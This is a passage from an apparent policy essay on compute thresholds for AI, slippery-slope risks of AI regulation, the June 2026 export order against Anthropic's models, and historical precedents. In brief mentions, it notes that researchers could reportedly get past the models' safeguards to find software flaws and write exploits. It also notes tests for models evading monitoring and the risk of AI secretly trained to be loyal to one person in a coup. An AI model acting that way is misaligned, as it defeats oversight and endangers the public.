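Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated a faster rate. They used scores on 38 tests to place 179 models on one scale of capability. They then estimated how much extra computing raises capability from three families of Meta's Llama models, each trained by a single method, and credited the rest of the progress to better methods. Their central estimate is that the computing needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold each year, but the range runs from no fall to fiftyfold.

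| Yearly fall in computing needed | Limit drops to one H100 | Limit drops to one gaming card |
|---|---|---|
| None (lowest estimate) | Never | Never |
| Threefold (the treaty's assumption) | 2.5 years | 4 years |
| Sixfold (central estimate) | 1.5 years | 2.4 years |
| Fiftyfold (highest estimate) | 8.5 months | 13 months |

The last column assumes that a top gaming card does about a fifth as much work per second as an H100. Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed about sevenfold by itself. Another discovery of that size would immediately shrink a 16-chip limit to about two chips.

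Home computers may catch up more slowly than the table suggests, because many improvements help large training runs more than small ones. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) gives a hypothetical example of a method that makes training only 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ FLOP but four times as efficient at 10²⁵ FLOP. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test for this effect.

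A government enforcing the limit could respond by lowering it and searching for ever smaller clusters. Scher and colleagues think inspectors could easily find a data center with 100,000 chips but might struggle to find one with fewer than 100. They acknowledge that the limit may have to drop to eight chips. They doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and say doing so is "certainly not morally desirable". The government could instead restrict research, so that the limit never has to fall, or leave the limit alone and let it gradually become useless.

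Critics can fairly call the treaty's restrictions on research a slippery slope, because its drafters argue that a limit on chips would not hold by itself and use this to justify a ban on publishing some discoveries. Anyone who supports the limit but rejects both the ban and the monitoring of home computers has to accept that the limit will not last.

The same arithmetic applies to reporting laws, but so far they are becoming weaker. President Biden's order set its threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP in October 2023. By October 2026, a developer could get the same capability from about 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP at the threefold rate, or 4.6 × 10²³ at the sixfold rate. The hypothetical start-up with 4,000 rented chips uses 1.2 × 10²⁵ FLOP. On either estimate, it could now train the kind of model the order was meant to cover, and California's SB 53 would not apply to it.

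Even the leading companies often train models below the threshold. On December 4, 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed that most Claude models released in 2026 had used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that some of these models set new performance records. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, called this "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking computing. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that Anthropic's strongest models may have used more, and that what matters is how much computing the most dangerous abilities require. Nesov's reply is reasonable, but the amount of computing those abilities require is also falling.

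To keep covering the same capability, legislators would have to lower the threshold repeatedly, and it might eventually reach hobbyists. American law doesn't lower it automatically. The official in charge under the FRONTIER Act could only raise the thresholds, and in California a state department can recommend changes but the legislature decides. The European Commission has more freedom, because it can change its threshold unless the European Parliament or the member states object.

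Governments could also measure something other than computing power. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before the later stages of training. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) objects that this measure misses what later training adds. Three of Anthropic's Sonnet models had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's capability index. Kaplan would instead test what finished models can do, whether they can evade monitoring, and how much of the work of building new systems is done by AI.

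A rule based on such tests would not have to extend to gaming computers just because training became cheaper. But nobody can test a model until it has been trained, and officials would have to know who developed it. The approach is much better suited to regulating a few well-known companies than to enforcing a worldwide ban, which must also catch secret projects.

### What records and precedents make easier

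A measure can also make a harsher one cheaper. Volokh imagines a vote on street cameras. A fifth of voters want no cameras, a fifth want cameras only without face recognition, and three-fifths like cameras with or without it. But 30 percent of the people who like cameras think they cost too much. A proposal for cameras with face recognition would get 42 percent of the vote and fail. Plain cameras would get 56 percent and pass. Once the city has paid for them, a proposal to add face recognition for free would get 60 percent. Nobody has changed their mind, but the people who wanted only plain cameras have helped to bring about something they oppose.

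Volokh advises asking what other actions a new source of information would make easier. The 2024 proposal on reporting training runs would have made few other actions easier, because the government could already find the 15 or so largest developers. A record of every exported AI chip's location would make it much easier to order particular owners to switch their chips off. Records of who bought hazardous DNA could similarly become the starting point for licensing scientists.

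Records can also remove a legal obstacle. Volokh's example is gun registration. American police can't search every home for guns, but if a state banned guns that people had already registered, a judge might accept the registration as grounds to search the owner's home. The Center for AI Policy's 2024 bill would have created a similar risk because it covered the sale or gift of a single chip. The Chip Security Act creates much less risk for Americans because it covers chips abroad.

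When a rule covers some people and exempts others, legislators have a reason to close the gap. Volokh calls this an equality slope, and DNA screening is the best example among the longtermist proposals. American screening began as voluntary guidance and is now a condition of federal research money. NTI argues for a wider law on the grounds that everyone else is exempt. A prediction in 2010 that the guidance would become compulsory would have been largely right. Still, each step has extended or tightened the same check on purchases, and none has led to cameras in laboratories or permits to do biology.

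Some laws and bills on AI developers have been stricter than earlier ones, and others have been milder. Illinois added outside audits less than a year after California passed SB 53, which suggests political momentum. But SB 53 was a milder replacement for SB 1047, and the Center for AI Policy's second bill was narrower than its first. In *Reacting to the Possibility of Slippage*, Volokh suggests preventing momentum from building by combining proposals into a compromise that gives each side something, so neither looks like the winner. The FRONTIER Act resembles such a compromise, since it would give safety advocates federal audits and the industry relief from some state laws.

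Precedents can also change what people consider normal. In 1979 the Supreme Court ruled that police don't need a warrant to record the numbers a person dials. When Congress debated tracking people's internet use in 2001, Volokh recalls, both sides mostly took the ruling for granted and argued over whether web pages were like phone numbers. Scher and colleagues similarly use precedents to defend constant monitoring of data centers, pointing out that two government inspectors are based at every commercial nuclear plant in the United States and that meat companies can't slaughter animals unless inspectors are present. The comparison is fair for a building full of machines, but it doesn't justify monitoring scientists. Even so, a government that had accepted constant monitoring of data centers might find monitoring scientists less strange.

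Volokh also argues that voters who have no time to study a small proposal may reasonably distrust it if its backers are known to want a larger one, though debaters usually consider this shortcut unfair. His argument counts against MIRI, which asked for more reporting in 2024 and presents notice of training runs as an early step toward a worldwide halt. It counts much less against the Heritage Foundation's support for tracking chips. Volokh treats this distrust as a presumption that a clearly good proposal can overcome, and he admits that the shortcut may worsen political debate.

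### The June 2026 order against Anthropic

The harshest American measure against an AI model so far was an export control, and it did not grow out of a milder AI safety law. On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 mostly to organizations it had vetted. Three days later Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to get a license before any foreigner used either model. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that the order applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States. The company said it couldn't block only foreigners at such short notice, so it disabled both models for everyone.

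According to press reports that Mayer Brown summarizes, another American company had warned officials that researchers could get around the models' safeguards, then use the models to find unknown software flaws and write code to exploit them. Anthropic considered the weaknesses minor and said other companies' models had them too. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* quotes Anthropic's warning that applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

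The order relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 and on a regulation about foreign military intelligence. Bloomberg Law's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls this use of export-control law unprecedented. The department had never treated a model itself, as opposed to its weights or code, as a controlled technology. It also treated using the model over the internet as an export, although it had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software was not one. As Mayer Brown points out, Congress was considering a bill to let the department regulate remote access, which suggests legislators thought the department lacked that power.

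On June 26 Lutnick exempted some "trusted partners" and Anthropic's staff from the order on Mythos. The department ended the order on June 30, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5* (2026). Fable's users had lost access for up to 18 days. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada had meanwhile sued, arguing among other things that the order exceeded the government's authority.

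The order collected no information about the public, but it would do badly on the question about review. The government did not publish the letter or its reasons, and the department that issued the order also decided when to end it. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) reports speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, since the Defense Department had labeled it a supply-chain risk in February. The German broadcaster DW describes the order as an escalation of a dispute that followed failed talks over military and intelligence use of Anthropic's technology. This does not prove that the order was retaliation, but the secrecy makes that hard to rule out.

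Officials issued the order under powers that Congress had granted for other reasons, so critics of longtermism can't blame it on a longtermist law. These officials belonged to an administration that had boasted of removing restrictions on AI, and defeating every bill in California and New York would not have stopped them.

But the order supports the critics' broader worry about how later governments reuse powers. Officials applied an export law to a chatbot's users, including foreigners living in the United States. A chip registry or a permit system would give such officials more tools. People who draft these laws can't choose who will run the agency in ten years, though they often picture a careful regulator. They should ask what an administration that disliked a particular company could do with each clause.

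The FRONTIER Act's emergency procedure partly addresses this concern, since it would have given Anthropic a hearing and a deadline. An official could still try to avoid the procedure by citing foreign spying instead of catastrophe, so Congress would have to say whether officials could still use export controls when their real worry is what a model can do.

### Control in fewer hands

Mild rules might also lead to harsh results by reducing the number of people who control AI. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make this objection in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, which would leave time to adapt. They oppose policies that limit who can obtain powerful AI, such as licensing or restrictions on open models, which they call nonproliferation.

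Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI nonproliferation becomes harder to enforce as knowledge spreads and costs fall, so a government that insists on it must keep tightening control. They also argue that it makes the public depend on a few companies. If thousands of products use the same model, one weakness in it affects them all, and fewer independent researchers can study the technology or build defenses. They prefer to make society more resilient, for instance by improving defenses against cyberattacks whether or not the attackers use AI.

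Concentration can also reinforce itself politically. Volokh shows in *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* that a decision can change who has influence over later ones. He is writing about voting rules, but the same could happen with permits. A company that held one of ten permits would profit from keeping the number at ten, and would have plenty of money to lobby for stricter conditions. A few companies could end up ruling even if no official wanted that.

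The June order shows how quickly access can narrow. When officials relaxed it, they first let a group of American organizations that run and defend critical infrastructure use Mythos again. The same day, another AI developer said that, at the government's request, it was releasing its new models first to a "small group of trusted partners". Officials had a plausible reason, since people who defend power grids need to find flaws before attackers do. But a company's access to the best tools then depended partly on its standing with the government.

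Narayanan and Kapoor's objection is strongest against licensing and MIRI's treaty, and much weaker against disclosure laws, which don't limit who may build a model. It also depends on their forecast of slow change. Scher and colleagues reply that defenders may win in the long run but lose at first. AI might eventually secure every important computer system, for example, but there would probably be a period when it could attack systems that hadn't been fixed yet. If that period is short and the damage repairable, Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is better. If it is long or deadly, some temporary restriction of access would be easier to defend.

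### Bank reports, nuclear secrets and encryption

Three older American systems show how restrictions of this kind have developed over decades.

Bank reporting grew steadily after Congress began requiring it in 1970. In 1976 the Supreme Court ruled that the Constitution gives customers no protection when the government obtains their records from a bank. In 1986 Congress made it a crime to split up deposits to avoid reports. It authorized compulsory reports of suspicious transactions in 1992, and after the attacks of September 11, 2001, it told banks to verify new customers' identities. By 2023 financial firms were filing about 4.6 million suspicious-activity reports a year. Each extension cost banks little because they already had the staff and records, much as in Volokh's camera example. Congress and officials have sometimes loosened the requirements. In 2025, for instance, the Treasury exempted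 American companies from a newer duty to report their owners.

Nuclear secrecy was harsh from the start and did not spread to other fields. Under the Atomic Energy Act of 1946, information about making atomic weapons is secret from the moment anyone produces it, even a private citizen, unless officials release it. Lawyers call such information "born secret". Scher and colleagues cite this as a precedent for restricting AI research, but note that nobody has settled whether applying it to private work is constitutional. Officials abused the secrecy early on. In a 1947 memo, the Atomic Energy Commission told staff to withhold documents about human experiments if they might upset the public or lead to lawsuits.

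Around 1980 the government tried to extend similar control to research on codes. Bobby Inman, the director of the National Security Agency, sought influence over what academics published, but the two sides settled on only a voluntary review. The nuclear example therefore gives little support to the idea that secrecy in one science inevitably spreads to others, and more to the fear that officials will use secrecy to protect themselves.

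Encryption controls, by contrast, became looser. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a weapon, and software companies could generally export only products with keys of about 40 bits. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and in 1997 a graduate student used around 250 computers to find the right one in three and a half hours, so keys of the permitted length offered little protection. In 1993 the government had proposed a more intrusive system called the Clipper chip, which would have let officials unlock encrypted phone calls. The public and the industry rejected it, and by 2000 the government had dropped most of the export controls.

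The same thing happened to a limit on computer exports. In 1999 Apple's Power Mac G4, a desktop machine, was fast enough to fall under export rules for high-performance computers. Apple boasted about this in advertisements, and the government soon raised the limit rather than control ordinary computers. Commercial pressure was strong enough to defeat a national security agency in the 1990s, though a government that feared extinction might choose differently.

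Three examples can't establish a general rule, but they suggest which measures might expand. Bank reporting grew because businesses did the work and most customers hardly noticed, whereas the encryption rules weakened because they cost a rich industry sales. Checks on customers who buy DNA or chips resemble bank reporting, so they may well expand. Rules on AI developers may be more likely to weaken, because the industry is rich enough to resist them.

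### How to keep a mild measure mild

Supporters of a proposal can reduce these risks in the text of the law, most simply with a sunset clause, which ends a power on a fixed date unless legislators renew it. Section 215 of the Patriot Act of 2001 let investigators demand business records relevant to terrorism, and the government secretly interpreted it to allow the bulk collection of most Americans' phone records. Congress had given the section an end date and extended it several times. After Edward Snowden exposed the program, the next deadline forced a vote in 2015 that ended the bulk collection, and the section lapsed in 2020.

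A sunset clause therefore works slowly and needs somebody to reveal what the government is doing, but it is still better than nothing. SB 53, the Chip Security Act and the Senate bill on DNA screening don't have one, and their supporters could add one without giving up much. Sellers of DNA need stable rules, so a review every five or ten years would suit them better than an annual vote.

The government can also choose equipment that makes the harsher measure difficult. In Volokh's example, a city could buy cameras that don't work with face recognition. Scher and colleagues describe a similar option for data centers. With the methods of 2025, training a model requires chips to exchange data much faster than running an existing model does. Inspectors could therefore connect chips with slow cables and let the owner run any existing model. This would limit training without anyone reading users'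 questions. However, new training methods might work despite the slow cables, and the treaty would also allow more intrusive checks.

Legal rights can also keep mild measures from leading to harsh ones. Volokh argues that a constitutional right may make modest regulation easier to pass, because people who fear harsher rules know that courts would stop them. Congress could partly achieve this by forbidding the police to use chip or DNA records for unrelated investigations. A later Congress could repeal the ban, but it would have to do so in public.

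Some longtermists work directly on preventing seizures of power. Davidson, whose work on training methods bears on the computing limits, wrote the report *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) with Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar for Forethought, an Oxford research group whose staff include William MacAskill. They observe that anyone seizing a country has so far needed many soldiers and officials, who can refuse to help, but sufficiently capable AI could do those people's work. The danger would be greatest if AI systems obeyed one leader, if someone had secretly trained them to be loyal to a particular person, or if a small group had access to abilities that nobody else had.

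Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want AI systems, including military ones, to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. They propose independent audits for hidden loyalties, and they want several institutions to have access to the most advanced systems so that each can check the others. These proposals are hard to reconcile with the idea that longtermists are indifferent to tyranny. They don't address the worry about records, though, because a government could misuse a chip registry without staging a coup. Concern about coups also gives longtermists a reason to oppose some plans from their own side, since merging the leading AI projects into one would put the most powerful systems under a single chain of command.

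Contrary to the slippery slope argument, Scher and colleagues at MIRI argue that waiting would make later controls harsher. At present, they say, a government could concentrate on large training runs. Once somebody trains a model that is dangerous to use, the government will also have to control what people do with existing models, which "would require more invasive measures". By then, chips will have spread to more places, and some governments may have built secret data centers.

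This argument has some force, because monitoring everyone's use of AI would intrude on far more people than monitoring a few data centers. The June order also shows what can happen when a government has prepared no better tool. An official who can demand a fix, hold a hearing and suspend one model for 45 days has less reason to cut off every foreigner's access. Just Security predicted that, without broader safety rules, the Commerce Department might have to issue more private orders to single companies.

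The argument supports a well-designed emergency procedure better than it supports a worldwide halt. It holds only if a future government will want harsh controls, which depends on how dangerous the models turn out to be. People who expect less danger than MIRI does therefore have less reason to support early action. Kemp's evidence on crises also suggests that leaders may use harsh powers even when milder ones are available. And people could defend almost any restriction as a way to avoid a worse one later, so anyone who makes this argument for a particular measure should be able to name the harsher measure it would prevent and explain how.
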